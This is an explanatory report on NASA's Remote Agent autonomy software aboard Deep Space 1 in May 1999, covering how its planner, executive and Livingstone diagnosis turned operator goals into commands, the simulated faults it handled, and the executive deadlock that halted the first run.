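# NASA's Remote Agent and later spacecraft planners: what explicit goals did for verification and trust

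## What does it mean to command a spacecraft by goals?

In goal-based commanding, people state the results they want from a spacecraft, and software works out the commands that should produce them. The older method, still widely used, is the command sequence, a list of commands with fixed times that engineers write on the ground and the spacecraft carries out in order. In May 1999, NASA let experimental goal-based software called the Remote Agent control a probe in deep space. NASA has since used goal-based planners on an Earth satellite and for several Mars rovers. Supporters have long hoped that readable goals would make such software easier to check and trust, and the record of these missions is the best evidence on whether they do.

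The probe, Deep Space 1, left Cape Canaveral on 24 October 1998 to test 12 technologies new to interplanetary flight, according to NASA's *10 Things* (2018). They included an ion engine, which gives a very gentle but efficient push by accelerating charged xenon, and a navigation system that worked out the probe's position from its own pictures. The spacecraft flew past the asteroid Braille in 1999 and photographed the comet Borrelly in 2001. The Remote Agent was the last of the 12 to get its first test, Rayman (1999) wrote in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* two days before that test began.

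### Timed commands and wanted results

In *Remote Agent Experiment*, the system's developers Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) imagine operators who tell the spacecraft to photograph certain asteroids during the next week and to thrust 90% of the time. The operators don't specify when to take each picture or mention switching on the camera. They also don't specify how to divide the week between the two requests, which compete for time because Deep Space 1 could not take pictures while thrusting and had to turn to aim its camera. Thrusting 90% of the time leaves about 17 hours for all the turning and photographing.

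With a command sequence, people settle all of that beforehand. The sequence for the same week would give set times for shutting down the engine, turning toward the first asteroid, taking images with the camera, and every other step until the next stretch of thrusting. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, describes how a team normally writes one. A mission plan first sets which investigations will happen and when. Engineers then translate the plan into commands, some as small as opening a valve and others as large as turning the main antenna to Earth. They often run the commands on a simulator to predict how the spacecraft will respond, and revise them if the predicted response is unsatisfactory. They radio the finished sequence, typically dozens or hundreds of commands, to the spacecraft as one unit, and a program on board issues each command at its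 scheduled time.

A goal in the Remote Agent could also be much smaller than a week of asteroid pictures. For the part of the system that carried out plans, Bernard and colleagues define a goal as a state that must hold for a specified length of time. Their simplest example is keeping a device on from time *x* to time *y*. A plain sequence of timed commands would switch the device on at *x*, but if the device dropped out ten minutes later, the sequence would not switch it back on. Given the goal, the software must keep checking the device until *y* and issue whatever commands will restore it if it goes off.

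In this report, an explicit goal is a wanted state or result, stored in a form people can read and edit, from which the software works out what to do. Commanding by goals is an old idea in control engineering. Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998), in *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, compare it to feedback control, in which an engineer specifies the intended behavior and a mechanism keeps correcting the system until the error disappears. The Remote Agent added broader goals, which covered the activities of several subsystems over days, and a place where people could look them up. With ordinary flight software, the programmer decides on the result but writes down only the steps.

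### What a fixed sequence costs

On the day the Remote Agent took control, Deep Space 1 was 120 million kilometers from Earth, and a radio signal took over 13 minutes to make the round trip, by Rayman's figures. Controllers therefore saw the spacecraft as it had been more than six minutes earlier, and any correction would take as long again to arrive, so they could not steer it by hand through anything that happened quickly.

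Most of the time, though, nobody on Earth is monitoring the spacecraft. Engineers designed Cassini, the Saturn probe NASA launched in 1997, to be in contact with Earth for eight hours once a week outside its busy periods. Spacecraft of that era generally could not get prompt help from Earth between contacts, as Pell and colleagues point out, so a fault just after one session could go unattended for days.

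Longer contact is hard to get because antennas are scarce. NASA talks to its distant spacecraft through the Deep Space Network, a set of large dishes in California, Spain and Australia. Johnston (2025), in *Scheduling NASA's Deep Space Network in the Artemis Era*, counts about 50 missions sharing 14 antennas and expects demand to double within a decade. The network normally settles its schedule 16 to 18 weeks ahead, largely so that missions can plan their command sequences around it. Deep-space teams then load those sequences weeks before they run, and late changes are difficult, according to Dhamani, Johnston and Lucena (2021), in *A Demand Access Paradigm for NASA's Deep Space Network*. This works well for a planned flyby but poorly for a comet outburst, which nobody can predict months ahead. Rayman had already given the antenna shortage as a reason for the Remote Agent in 1999, because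 NASA wanted to fly many more spacecraft without spending more, and the network would have to spend less time on each.

Operators do not know exactly what the conditions on board will be when a sequence runs. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues make this central to their case for goals in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*. They argue that it makes sense for operators to say what the spacecraft should achieve in a given period and leave the moment-by-moment choices to software that has current readings. A sequence depends on a forecast of conditions on board. When a serious fault makes the forecast wrong, the usual response is to abandon the sequence and put the spacecraft into a safe mode, a low-activity state it can hold for days or weeks while people work out what to do. The remaining scientific observations in the sequence are then not made.

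Deep Space 1 experienced a mild example of this on 6 May 1999, eleven days before the Remote Agent's test, when its protective software detected a problem and put the probe into standby. The team restored its normal cruising configuration by early the next afternoon. But the switch to standby had deleted a software change that the Remote Agent needed, and engineers had to retransmit it, which took until 11 May, as Rayman reported.

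Engineers can write some flexibility into a sequence, as they did for Cassini. The probe had to fire its main engine at Saturn within a fixed window and without help from Earth, because the planet would block the radio link. If the engine shut down partway, the software would switch to the backup engine, restart the sequence, and recompute how much the probe still needed to change its speed. The solution was clever, but Pell and colleagues object that it did not generalize, because the designers had to shape both the sequence and the flight software around that single maneuver, and Cassini still could not write itself a new sequence for any other situation.

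Muscettola and colleagues argue more broadly that over a long mission in a harsh environment, failures can combine in too many ways for anyone to prepare a response to each. Designers cope by simplifying, for instance by assuming that only one thing will fail at a time, and the resulting software is either brittle or wasteful. People then have to handle what the software can't. Missions on the scale of Cassini had ground crews of 100 to 300, which Muscettola and colleagues attribute mainly to the work of preparing for extraordinary situations. They were arguing for their own system, so their claims deserve some skepticism, but their reasoning about combinations seems right. It applies most strongly to spacecraft that spend long periods out of contact.

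### Why operators like fixed sequences anyway

Ten years after the flight, Dvorak, Ingham and colleagues (2009), in an overview of goal-based operations, still described command sequencing as the prevalent way of working. Habit is part of the reason, but a fixed list of timed commands also lets engineers simulate the whole period and know what state each device should be in at any minute. When data come down, they compare the readings with the prediction and investigate where the two differ.

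Goals weaken that comparison. The more activities the spacecraft starts on its own, the harder it is for people on the ground to say which detailed state it will be in at a given moment. Pell and colleagues concede that this makes it very difficult to keep ground commands from interfering with those the onboard software has issued. Suppose an engineer decides to reset a piece of electronics. Under a sequence she can look up whether anything will be using it, but under goals the answer may depend on a plan the spacecraft made an hour ago. She could force the spacecraft into a known state first, but that interrupts everything else it was doing.

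Bernard and colleagues reply that the Remote Agent does not differ in any important way from software that operators already live with. Attitude control, which keeps a spacecraft pointed the right way, responds to current readings rather than direct orders. Engineers predict its behavior only within bounds and gain confidence in it by testing. The comparison holds only in part, because a pointing controller has a narrow job, whereas a planner can combine many activities in many orders. The same developers acknowledge that the range of possible behaviors was far too large for them to test exhaustively. The operators' unease therefore had a technical basis, even if Bernard and colleagues were also right that people would have to give up expecting "complete predictability".

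### The parts of a goal-commanded spacecraft

Several pieces of software sit between the goal and the hardware. A planner chooses and schedules activities to meet the goals within the constraints. For the asteroid request, it would add the turns and camera activities that the operators didn't mention and schedule them between periods of thrusting. An executive then carries out the plan by sending commands and checking their effects.

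The planner needs a domain model, which describes the spacecraft's activities and the constraints among them. The model is declarative, meaning that it states what must be true (no pictures while thrusting, for example) and leaves the order of steps to other code. Much of its content comes from flight rules, which are limits, such as those on pointing or power, that a spacecraft must never violate. Engineers traditionally use these rules to check a sequence after it is written, whereas the Remote Agent's planner used them to build the plan.

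The code that works on the model is called an engine, in the software sense. It searches for a plan or executes one, and it contains no facts about any particular spacecraft. Bernard and colleagues intended their engines to be reused unchanged, with a new model for each mission. A mistake in an engine can therefore carry over to later missions, unlike a mistake in one spacecraft's model.

Fault protection, which conventional spacecraft also have, is software that detects failures and puts the spacecraft into a safe state. Replanning means making a new plan because a failure or a changed state has made the old one unusable. For instance, if a camera will not switch off, a planner can produce a new schedule that allows for the extra power it draws, and the mission continues.

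Commanding a spacecraft by goals doesn't require the planner to be on board. The Remote Agent could make its own plan on the spacecraft or execute one that people had prepared on Earth, and the teams running NASA's 2004 Mars rovers kept their planner on the ground.

An autonomous spacecraft's goals, the model that defines how its software may pursue them, and the code that reasons and acts can each cause a failure, though discussions often treat them as one thing. In the asteroid example, operators might name the wrong asteroid, and the spacecraft would photograph it. The model might lack the rule that the main engine must be off during a picture, in which case the planner could schedule both at once without breaking any rule it had, and the images would be blurred by vibration. Or the goals and the model might both be correct, and the executive's code might still stop halfway through a sound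 plan. The interface, the software that passes commands to the rest of the spacecraft and brings readings back, can also fail. If it loses a message, the executive will act on outdated information about the hardware.

The goal layer consists of the stored goals and the domain model. An operator who reads the goals can spot the wrong asteroid, and an engineer who knows the spacecraft has a fair chance of noticing the missing rule. Neither would find the faulty executive or the lost message this way, because the goal layer does not describe the engines and interfaces where those errors lie. The later sections classify each failure by the part in which it arose.

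## How did the Remote Agent turn a goal into commands?

The mission profile, the Remote Agent's stored list of what operators wanted, held two requests for the flight. Deep Space 1 was to spend an hour each day on orbit determination (working out where it was and whether it was on course), and it was to run its ion engine for at most 12 hours. Neither request mentioned a camera, but the probe found its position by photographing asteroids, so an hour of orbit determination meant choosing asteroids, turning toward each one, preparing the camera and taking pictures, all while the ion engine was not thrusting.

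The planner and the executive worked out those steps and carried them out with help from two other programs. The Mission Manager kept the profile and selected goals for the coming period, and Livingstone diagnosed faults and proposed repairs. The Remote Agent sent its commands to the ordinary flight software, which still operated the hardware.

### From the mission profile to a planning problem

Operators could edit the profile by radio. It could in principle have held every goal for a whole mission, but Bernard and colleagues expected people to keep changing it because, for example, antenna bookings could shift from week to week.

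The planner worked on one period, called a horizon, at a time, and entries in the profile called waypoints marked where each horizon ended. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes the cycle. On receiving a start command, the executive put the spacecraft into an idle state that it could hold indefinitely and requested a plan. The request gave the spacecraft's current state and a start time, which was the present time plus an allowance for planning, typically one to four hours. The Mission Manager then passed the planner this state and the goals that fell between the start time and the next waypoint. Each plan could include an activity for preparing the next plan, which would begin at the waypoint where the current one ended, so the spacecraft did not have to go idle again after a successful plan.

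"Goal" had a broad meaning in the Remote Agent. Smith and colleagues list eight types, some of which are not goals in the ordinary sense, such as waypoints and the operations team's estimate of the power available from the solar panels. An operator could also place a specific activity at a specific point in the schedule. The planner would treat that activity as a goal, check it against the domain model and add any supporting activities it required.

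The thrusting goal shows how much a readable goal can leave out. Read literally, "at most 12 hours" would be satisfied if the engine never started. Operators had set only an upper limit. The demand for thrust came from the probe's navigation software, which gave the planner a total thrusting time for the planning horizon and a thrust profile to follow. Someone who read only the mission profile could not have said when the engine would run, or for how long.

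### Timelines, tokens and compatibilities

The planner described the spacecraft with 18 state variables, such as the direction it was pointing, the mode of its camera and the state of its ion engine. A timeline shows how one state variable changes over a plan. A token is one value on a timeline over an interval, for instance "camera off" from noon until two. Some timelines held goals, others held the expected health of a device or the planner's own bookkeeping, and the rest held the tasks that the executive would perform.

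Older planners kept actions and states apart, but here a token could be either. Jónsson, Morris and colleagues (2000), in *Planning in Interplanetary Space*, defend the choice by pointing out that the difference is often unclear. Thrusting in some direction could be an action that requires the spacecraft to point that way, or a state that includes pointing that way. Holding a state can also take work, because something has to keep checking it. In their notation a token is

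⟨*v*, *P*(*x*), *s*, *e*⟩

where *v* is the state variable, *P* is the procedure running on it, *x* stands for the procedure's parameters, and *s* and *e* are the start and end times. For a thrusting token, the parameters include the heading and the thrust level.

The domain model consisted largely of rules called compatibilities, which specify the other tokens that must accompany a given token. A compatibility for a token *T* has the form

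*G* = Γ₁ ∨ Γ₂ ∨ … ∨ Γₙ

Each Γ is one acceptable arrangement, and at least one of them must hold. An arrangement is a list of subgoals that must all hold, and each subgoal requires that some token *T*′ exist in a stated relation to *T*. The relation could make parameters of the two tokens equal, or put bounds on the time between their starts and ends. Jónsson and colleagues allowed nothing more complicated so that the planner could check these relations quickly. A token with no acceptable arrangement could not appear in any plan.

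Engineers wrote the compatibilities in a special-purpose notation, the Domain Description Language. Bernard and colleagues reproduce the one for the ion engine. A thrusting token must lie inside a token for constant pointing along the same heading. Standby tokens, in which the engine is on but produces no thrust, must come immediately before and after the thrusting token. Thrusting adds 2,416 watts to the power in use while it lasts.

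An engineer who has never seen the planner's code can check that rule against what she knows about the engine. She might notice that the printed version lists the same 2,416 watts for every thrust level and ask whether that is right. The number matters because the highest power estimate allowed in the model was 2,500 watts, which would leave only 84 watts for every other activity the planner was counting.

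A turn from one target to another must follow constant pointing at the first and precede constant pointing at the second. How long a turn took and whether it was allowed depended on geometry that the model did not contain, so the planner obtained both from the attitude control software. Bernard and colleagues call this outside program and the navigation software "planning experts".

### How the planner filled in the missing steps

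The plan for the navigation hour began with little more than the goal and the spacecraft's current state. The planner first had to schedule the picture-taking window, because the navigation software needed a time before it could choose suitable asteroids. The software then supplied a set of asteroids to photograph, with constraints on their timing.

Each picture added requirements. The spacecraft had to point steadily at the asteroid, which required a turn beforehand. The camera had to be ready, and in the model it could become ready only by passing through a "turning on" stage. Another rule prohibited pictures during thrusting. The spacecraft also couldn't thrust during the turn, because thrusting required constant pointing. For the experiment, the team had arranged the goals so that the spacecraft kept its main antenna toward Earth while thrusting. A plan that interrupted thrusting for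 a single asteroid would look roughly like this.

| Timeline | Before the pictures | During the pictures | After the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ion engine | Thrusting, then standby | Standby | Standby, then thrusting |
| Pointing | Antenna to Earth, then a turn | Camera on the asteroid | A turn, then antenna to Earth |
| Camera mode | Off, then turning on | Ready | Turning off, then off |
| Camera activity | None | Taking images | None |

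The planner derived all of these entries from the compatibilities, the present state and the answers it received from the two experts.

The Remote Agent turned a goal into commands by search. Jónsson and colleagues call each open decision in a partial plan a flaw. A subgoal may lack a token to satisfy it, a token may not yet have a place on a timeline, a rule may offer several arrangements, or a variable may have no definite value. The planner selected a flaw, tried one way of resolving it, and computed what that choice implied for the rest of the plan. If this produced a contradiction, such as a turn that had to end before it began, the planner went back to its most recent choice and tried the next option, a method called chronological backtracking.

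The planner followed hand-written rules for which flaw to fix first and which options to try. When a "camera ready" token needed a "turning on" token before it, the planner first tried to add a new one in the earliest available gap. If that failed, it tried to use one already in the plan. As a last resort, it assumed that the camera had been turned on before the plan began, which could work only if "ready" was the first token on the camera's timeline. Under other rules, it scheduled the asteroids in order of priority and started rejecting them only when the window was full, so an hour of orbit determination did not require a set number of pictures.

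These rules could use only local information, such as the contents of the token at hand, which made it awkward to enforce a total. The operators' limit on thrusting over a whole horizon was one line in the profile, but to enforce it the planner had to add up separate periods of thrusting throughout the plan. The developers therefore added a timeline whose tokens carried a running sum. In the example Jónsson and colleagues draw, three periods of 40, 40 and 20 units take the sum from 0 to 40, then 80, then the limit of 100.

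Without this guidance, the basic search could not produce the plans the flight needed. The guidance was hard to write, and Jónsson and colleagues compare the rule language to assembly language, the low-level code that programmers normally avoid. They had wanted the domain model to describe only what was possible on the spacecraft, with search guidance kept elsewhere. But some logically correct descriptions made the planner search for far too long, so they added variables to the model purely to steer the search, which made the model fragile. This somewhat weakens the case for readable models, because a spacecraft engineer checking the flight rules would have come across entries that described nothing on the spacecraft.

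### What the planner guaranteed

Jónsson and colleagues proved that the basic search procedure is sound, meaning that whatever it returns passes a formal test for being a plan. They also proved that it is complete, meaning that if a valid plan exists, some series of choices will lead the procedure to one.

The formal test of a partial plan returns true, false or undetermined. In the Remote Agent, the result was false if the constraints contradicted one another. It was true if the constraints were consistent, the plan included the other tokens that each token's compatibility required, and every variable except the start and end times had a single value. Otherwise it was undetermined, and the search continued. Adding to a plan that tested false could never make it true, so the planner could abandon it without missing a valid plan.

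The completeness proof assumes an oracle that already has a valid plan and resolves every flaw to match it. Each token's compatibility requires another token to follow it on the same timeline, so every token in the oracle's plan is eventually considered. A real planner has no oracle, but it could backtrack through all the options. The hand-written rules excluded some of those options, and Jónsson and colleagues acknowledge that they could then no longer guarantee completeness. Smith and colleagues also note that there will always be requests for which a plan exists but the planner cannot find it in time.

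The planning procedure remained sound because the rules affected only which partial plans the planner examined and left the test unchanged. Smith and colleagues write that plans will be correct if the domain model entails the requirements on the spacecraft and the planner enforces the model. The test cannot catch a rule missing from the model, a wrong turn duration from the attitude control software or an optimistic power estimate from the ground. The soundness theorem also doesn't show that the Lisp program on the spacecraft implemented the procedure correctly, or that the executive would carry out the plan without error.

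### Plan sizes and computing limits

The spacecraft's processor ran at 25 megahertz, and the Remote Agent had 32 megabytes of memory. The Remote Agent used about 20% of the processor when the planner was inactive and 45% when the planner was running.

Bernard and colleagues report that the experiment's plans had 15 to 25 activities for the executive to perform. Including supporting states and bookkeeping, each plan had 50 to 80 tokens and 90 to 134 constraints, and took 50 to 90 minutes to generate. Jónsson and colleagues report a larger plan, with 154 tokens and 232 constraints, for which the planner examined 649 search nodes, each a partial plan. They report a search efficiency of 64%, so about 415 nodes would have been enough if the planner had never made a wrong choice.

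An hour is a long time to wait for such small schedules. The delay did no harm when the planner could prepare the next plan while the current one was running. Bernard and colleagues considered the planner unsuitable when an answer was needed within seconds or a few minutes, so other parts of the system had to handle sudden problems.

### From planned tasks to commands

The finished plan left most start and end times as ranges. If a turn took longer than expected, which would have made a plan with exact times fail, the executive could move the picture-taking later within its range and recalculate the times that depended on it.

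The tasks in the plan were also fairly abstract. One task in the navigation hour was to take a set of navigation images. The executive broke this task into individual camera commands and checked throughout that the camera stayed on. The developers wrote the procedures for breaking up tasks in the Execution Support Language, a programming language made for the purpose. A procedure could contain different methods for different circumstances.

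The procedure for thrusting is a good example. If the ion engine is in standby, the executive first makes sure a supporting unit has power. It then sends the desired thrust level and waits for confirmation. Once that arrives, it tells the attitude control software to switch to the control mode for thrusting and waits for confirmation again. If the engine is already thrusting, the executive only needs to send a single command to change the level. In any other state, the procedure reports failure.

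The executive had to preserve conditions as well as create them, and it used property locks to preserve them. A property is a fact about the spacecraft, such as a switch being on, and a task could lock a property it depended on. The executive kept its current estimates of these properties in a database. If sensor readings or a diagnosis from Livingstone changed the entry for a locked switch from on to off, the change triggered an event. A separate thread, running alongside the rest of the program, then interrupted every task that relied on the lock and tried to turn the switch back on. The tasks continued if it succeeded in time. If it missed a deadline in the plan, the executive put the spacecraft into a safe waiting state and requested a new plan.

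Locks were necessary partly because many tasks ran at once, and a repair for one could disrupt another. On Deep Space 1, the mechanism that swiveled the ion engine and the one that turned the solar panels communicated through a shared electronics board. Switching the board off and on again could restore contact with the engine's mechanism, but it also briefly cut off control of the solar panels. Choosing a sensible repair therefore required considering everything else the spacecraft was doing. Coordinating so many threads is difficult, and a mistake in the coordination code later caused the executive to deadlock in flight.

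### How Livingstone worked out what had failed

Suppose the executive commands a switch to turn off, and a sensor then measures a current of 0.3 amps through it. The switch may have stayed on, or the sensor may be wrong. Livingstone was designed to find the most likely explanation and then suggest what to do.

Livingstone's model gave each component a small set of possible modes. A switch had seven: on, off, popped on, popped off, stuck on, stuck off and unknown. Sensors also had modes, including failed ones, so Livingstone could attribute a bad reading to the sensor itself. The model covered 12 switches, 12 switch sensors and 3 current sensors, along with thrusters, valves and other devices.

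Livingstone used very little arithmetic. Software monitors first reduced each measurement to a category, so that 0.3 amps became "current is not zero". From the commands the executive had sent, Livingstone predicted the readings that each combination of component modes would produce, and it ruled out any combination that contradicted the actual readings. It then looked for the most likely of those that remained. If a switch's position sensor and the current sensor both indicated that the switch was on when it should have been off, one failed switch would normally be a better explanation than two sensors failing together.

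Livingstone could not check every combination of modes, because the 12 switches alone have 7¹², or nearly 14 billion. It therefore examined candidates in order of likelihood and used each contradiction to rule out other candidates that contained it. When no known mode fitted, Livingstone could still use the "unknown" mode to report that a component had failed, even if no engineer had foreseen how.

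Many AI researchers at the time thought that software that must react quickly should avoid this kind of reasoning, because the worst cases can take impossibly long. Muscettola and colleagues disagreed, citing experiments from the early 1990s on logical satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions can all be true together. Most instances were quick to settle, and the hard ones clustered near the boundary between solvable and unsolvable problems. From this they concluded that a carefully restricted reasoning program could work in real time on most real problems. Their conclusion depended on the sort of problems a spacecraft would produce, and it looks sounder for Livingstone than for the planner, which needed a lot of hand-written guidance and still took an hour.

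Livingstone proposed repairs by running the same search on the same model in the other direction. The executive gave it the conditions that had to hold, and it searched for the least demanding set of commands that would bring them about from the present state. Sometimes it could do this without a complete diagnosis. In one of the team's test cases, the spacecraft drifted off its proper attitude in a way that suggested one of two thruster valves had stuck closed, but Livingstone could not determine which. It recommended a different attitude control mode, which would work around either failure.

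### A camera switch that would not turn off

The team designed a test in which a single fault would trigger both of the Remote Agent's ways of responding. A real failure might not occur during the experiment, so they simulated one by feeding the software false readings. In the six-day version of the test, the plan included switching the camera off at the end of the navigation window, and the false readings made the switch appear to be stuck on.

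The first response was local recovery, which involved only the executive and Livingstone. The executive sent the command to switch off. From that command, Livingstone predicted that the switch sensor would read off and the current would fall to zero. When the readings disagreed, it concluded that the switch was still on and informed the executive, which requested a repair. The simplest repair was to send the command again. The task in the plan remained active during the retries. A fault that a retry could fix would not have changed the rest of the schedule, provided the planner had allowed the task some spare time.

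Here every retry failed, and Livingstone eventually diagnosed the switch as permanently stuck. That made the plan unusable, because its later tasks assumed the camera was off. The executive ended the task as a failure, discarded the rest of the plan, put the spacecraft into standby and then requested a new plan. The planner received the spacecraft's actual state, including the camera that would not turn off, and the Mission Manager supplied the remaining goals. The new plan allowed for the camera staying on.

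A switch stuck in the off position would have been worse, because no schedule could get pictures from a camera without power. In such cases the planner was supposed to achieve as much as it could with the equipment that still worked. Either way, the spacecraft would wait in standby while the planner ran, which took about an hour or more for plans of this size. The conventional fault protection also stayed active. The team set the Remote Agent to react to slightly smaller deviations so that it would normally act first, but if it took too long, the older software would shut it down and handle the fault.

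In the six-day test, the team removed the false readings while the second plan was running, and the ground told Livingstone that the switch was working again. In March 1999, the Deep Space 1 project decided that the Remote Agent should not switch the camera off after each use, because of concerns about temperature. In the two-day version prepared for the flight, the team therefore kept the simulated fault active for the entire test, so that the Remote Agent could never turn the camera off. This took little work late in the project, but it meant that a simulated fault was enforcing an actual operating restriction. An engineer who read only the goals and the planner's rules would have expected the camera to go off.

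## What happened when the Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1?

The Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1 twice in May 1999. The first run began on 17 May and should have lasted two days, but the executive deadlocked early the next morning and the team halted the run that afternoon. On 21 May the software ran for about six more hours, after which the team reported that it had met 100% of its objectives.

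### The objectives

Deep Space 1 was a test mission, and its managers required a formal list of validation objectives for each of the 12 technologies on board. Nayak and colleagues list 13 for the Remote Agent. The planner had to make plans on board, replan after a failure, have the next plan ready when the current one ended, accept changes to its goals from the ground, and reject low-priority goals it could not achieve. The executive had to start the planning process, carry out plans made on board or on Earth, accept low-level commands, respond when a plan failed, and maintain required conditions despite faults. Livingstone had to confirm that commands had worked, diagnose failures and recover from them, and accept corrections from the ground to its estimate of the spacecraft's state.

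The team could meet any of these by showing the ability once. The list set no success rate or minimum time for the software to run without trouble. That was reasonable for a first flight, but it limits how much we can conclude from a perfect score.

### Why six days became two

The team designed two test scenarios in mid-1997 and kept them largely unchanged until early 1999. A 12-hour scenario would come first, to build the project's confidence. The planner would run on the ground, and the executive and Livingstone would carry out the finished plan on the spacecraft. The plan included asteroid pictures, a simulated sensor failure and a low-level command to flip a switch, but no thrusting. The planner would still have to reject some goals, because the time set aside for pictures was too short for all the requested asteroids.

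The six-day scenario was the full test, with planning on board. While the spacecraft carried out its first plan, operators would change the goals for the later part of the test. The simulated camera fault would then make the first plan unusable. The second plan would include time to prepare a third, so the spacecraft could go straight from one to the next. During the third plan, the team would simulate two more faults, a loss of communication with an electronics unit and a thruster valve stuck closed.

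In March 1999 the project imposed two restrictions that the six-day scenario could not meet. The first banned switching the camera off, which the scenario did three times, not counting the failed attempt. The second limited thrust to 12 hours, to keep Deep Space 1 on track for its asteroid flyby in July, but the scenario had about four days of thrust. The team compressed it into a two-day version with about 12 hours of thrust and left the simulated camera fault on throughout.

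| Scenario | Planning | Planned thrust | Simulated faults | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-hour | On the ground | None | Sensor | Never flown |
| Six-day | On board | About 4 days | Camera switch, electronics unit, thruster valve | Never flown |
| Two-day | On board | About 12 hours | Based on the six-day set | Halted on 18 May, after the camera fault |
| Six-hour | On board | A short period | Electronics unit, sensor, thruster valve | Ran on 21 May without the thrust |

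The project skipped the 12-hour test because it ran short of time. It had set aside three weeks from 10 May, enough for a second attempt if something went wrong. Recovering from the 6 May standby episode took the first week, and managers then reclaimed the third to prepare for the flyby. With one week left, they agreed to go directly to the two-day test.

Bernard and colleagues define six levels of autonomy. At level 1 the ground sends commands that bypass the executive, at level 3 the executive carries out a plan made on Earth, and at level 6 people supply only goals. They had designed the experiment to start at level 3 and work up, but without the 12-hour test, the Remote Agent's first hours in charge of a real spacecraft were at level 6.

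### Monday 17 May: an unexpected search

Controllers handed over the spacecraft by radio on Monday morning. At 11:04 Pacific time they received a telemetry packet confirming that the test had begun, and the planner soon began work on its first plan.

The team tracked the planner's progress on a graph of its search depth against the number of partial plans it had examined. A planner that never had to undo a choice would trace a straight diagonal line. In flight, the line strayed much further from the diagonal than it had on Sunday, when the team ran what it believed was the same problem on a ground testbed. The planner was backtracking much more and might run out of time if it continued, and the team could see no reason for the difference.

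The planner still finished with a correct plan. The team later traced the discrepancy to the navigation software's file of asteroid targets. The spacecraft's copy differed from the testbed's, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem from the one in the rehearsal.

Bernard and colleagues count this as a success because the planner handled a last-minute change in its goals. Rayman also took it as a sign of robustness. They have a point, since software that could only repeat its rehearsals would be of little use in deep space. But the change was accidental, and one plan made from one altered file is weak evidence of general robustness. The episode also exposed a weakness in how the team predicted the onboard planner's behavior. They used an identical copy on the ground, whose predictions were reliable only to the extent that the two planners' input files matched. Reading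 the mission profile would not have revealed the mismatch, because the profile did not name the asteroids.

After years of asking operators to accept software whose exact behavior nobody could predict, the developers admitted that they too felt uncomfortable when their planner departed from what it had done in rehearsal. They concluded that people should base their confidence on how the planner handles the parts of a problem. The planner had never been given this combination of pictures, but the team had tested how it handled each picture goal. That argument works best when the parts have little effect on each other, but Bernard and colleagues report that much of the difficulty in checking the planner's model came from unexpected interactions between its parts.

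### The camera fault and the second plan

The simulated camera fault came next. As intended, the Remote Agent tried several times to switch the camera off, failed, and made a second plan with the camera left on. The spacecraft was already carrying out that plan when Rayman wrote his log entry at 8:15 that evening.

Rayman called the fault a surprise for the Remote Agent "courtesy of the operations team". The developers had rehearsed a stuck camera switch since the first version of the six-day scenario, so it didn't surprise them. The planner could even schedule the scripts that set off the simulated failures, using a timeline for "special activities" in its model, but the model didn't specify that these scripts would cause faults.

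During the night, the spacecraft made long turns to point its camera at the asteroids. It could not communicate with Earth while taking the pictures. It collected all the planned images, turned to the thrust direction, went through the engine's start-up steps and began to thrust.

### Tuesday 18 May: the engine stays on

At about 7:00 on Tuesday morning, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had not sent the command to stop thrusting. The spacecraft was healthy, and parts of the Remote Agent were still running, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan. Two of its threads were deadlocked, waiting for each other. The team traced the deadlock to a race condition in the executive's code.

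Nothing was in danger, and stopping the software immediately would have destroyed evidence about its internal state, so the team left it as it was and investigated. The executive could still accept low-level commands, and the team used several to find out more. Over nine hours passed before controllers ended the run. SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), a copy of an official statement, puts the halt command at 4:10 that afternoon.

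According to Rayman, the engine was shut down by a backup command that the Remote Agent had issued when it started the engine. This was probably the thrust timer, which Bernard and colleagues list among the executive's tasks and which stopped the engine after a set time. The shutdown was set in advance, as in a command sequence, and it protected the spacecraft from a failure in the software that was supposed to respond to events as they happened.

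The team estimated that it had met about 70% of its objectives before the halt. It had seen the Remote Agent plan on board, replan after a fault, take pictures and start thrusting. It had not yet seen one plan follow directly from another, or seen Livingstone deal with the remaining simulated faults.

### Who diagnosed the bug?

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, gave the Remote Agent much of the credit for finding its own bug. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, JPL's press release of 7 June 1999, said the software could "play doctor" to itself and had supplied all the clues that scientists needed. In the release, Nicola Muscettola, one of the developers, said it had provided a list of possible reasons for the bug. The idea spread to the trade press, where McHale wrote of software able to diagnose and fix its own problems.

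Bernard and colleagues report that during the flight, the Remote Agent sent down a short packet for each significant event, including the messages its components exchanged with each other and with the flight software. These packets averaged only 10 bits per second. From them the team could tell that the software was still running, that it had not abandoned the plan in the normal way, and that the problem was more than a single unsent command. The software must therefore have stopped executing the plan in a way nobody had anticipated. People found the error in the code by late Tuesday afternoon and wrote a correction.

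The technical account is more convincing, partly because Livingstone's model covered only the spacecraft's equipment, not the executive's threads, so Livingstone could not diagnose a deadlock between them. The Remote Agent did not repair itself either, since the error was still in the code when the software ran again on Friday.

The press release is partly true, because the Remote Agent's reports and its ability to answer commands made the diagnosis much faster. The credit belongs to the developers who designed those reports. Bernard and colleagues conclude from the experience that teams should design telemetry early and use it as their main debugging tool throughout development, so that they have the same view of the software in flight as on the ground.

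### Friday 21 May: a missing confirmation

On Tuesday night the team put together a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining 30% of the objectives. Designing, building and testing it took about 10 hours. The project approved the scenario on Wednesday but declined to upload the fix for the deadlock, so the software that ran on Friday could have deadlocked again. The team considered this unlikely in so short a run, but prepared a procedure for meeting most of the objectives if it happened.

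Pandu Nayak, deputy manager of the software's development at NASA's Ames Research Center, said in JPL's release that the ground team would have needed days to write a new plan by hand. The 10 hours of overnight work make his claim plausible. People still had to choose the goals and faults and test the whole scenario, but they didn't have to schedule each command.

The run began at 7:15 on Friday morning with three new simulated faults, which Rayman describes in his next log. An electronics unit appeared to fail, and the Remote Agent restored it by reactivating it. Next, a sensor gave a false reading, and Livingstone correctly traced the fault to the sensor rather than the device it was measuring. Finally, a thruster appeared to be stuck closed, and the Remote Agent switched to a control mode that did not need it. The sensor fault was similar to the one planned for the abandoned 12-hour test,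 and the other two matched the later faults in the six-day scenario.

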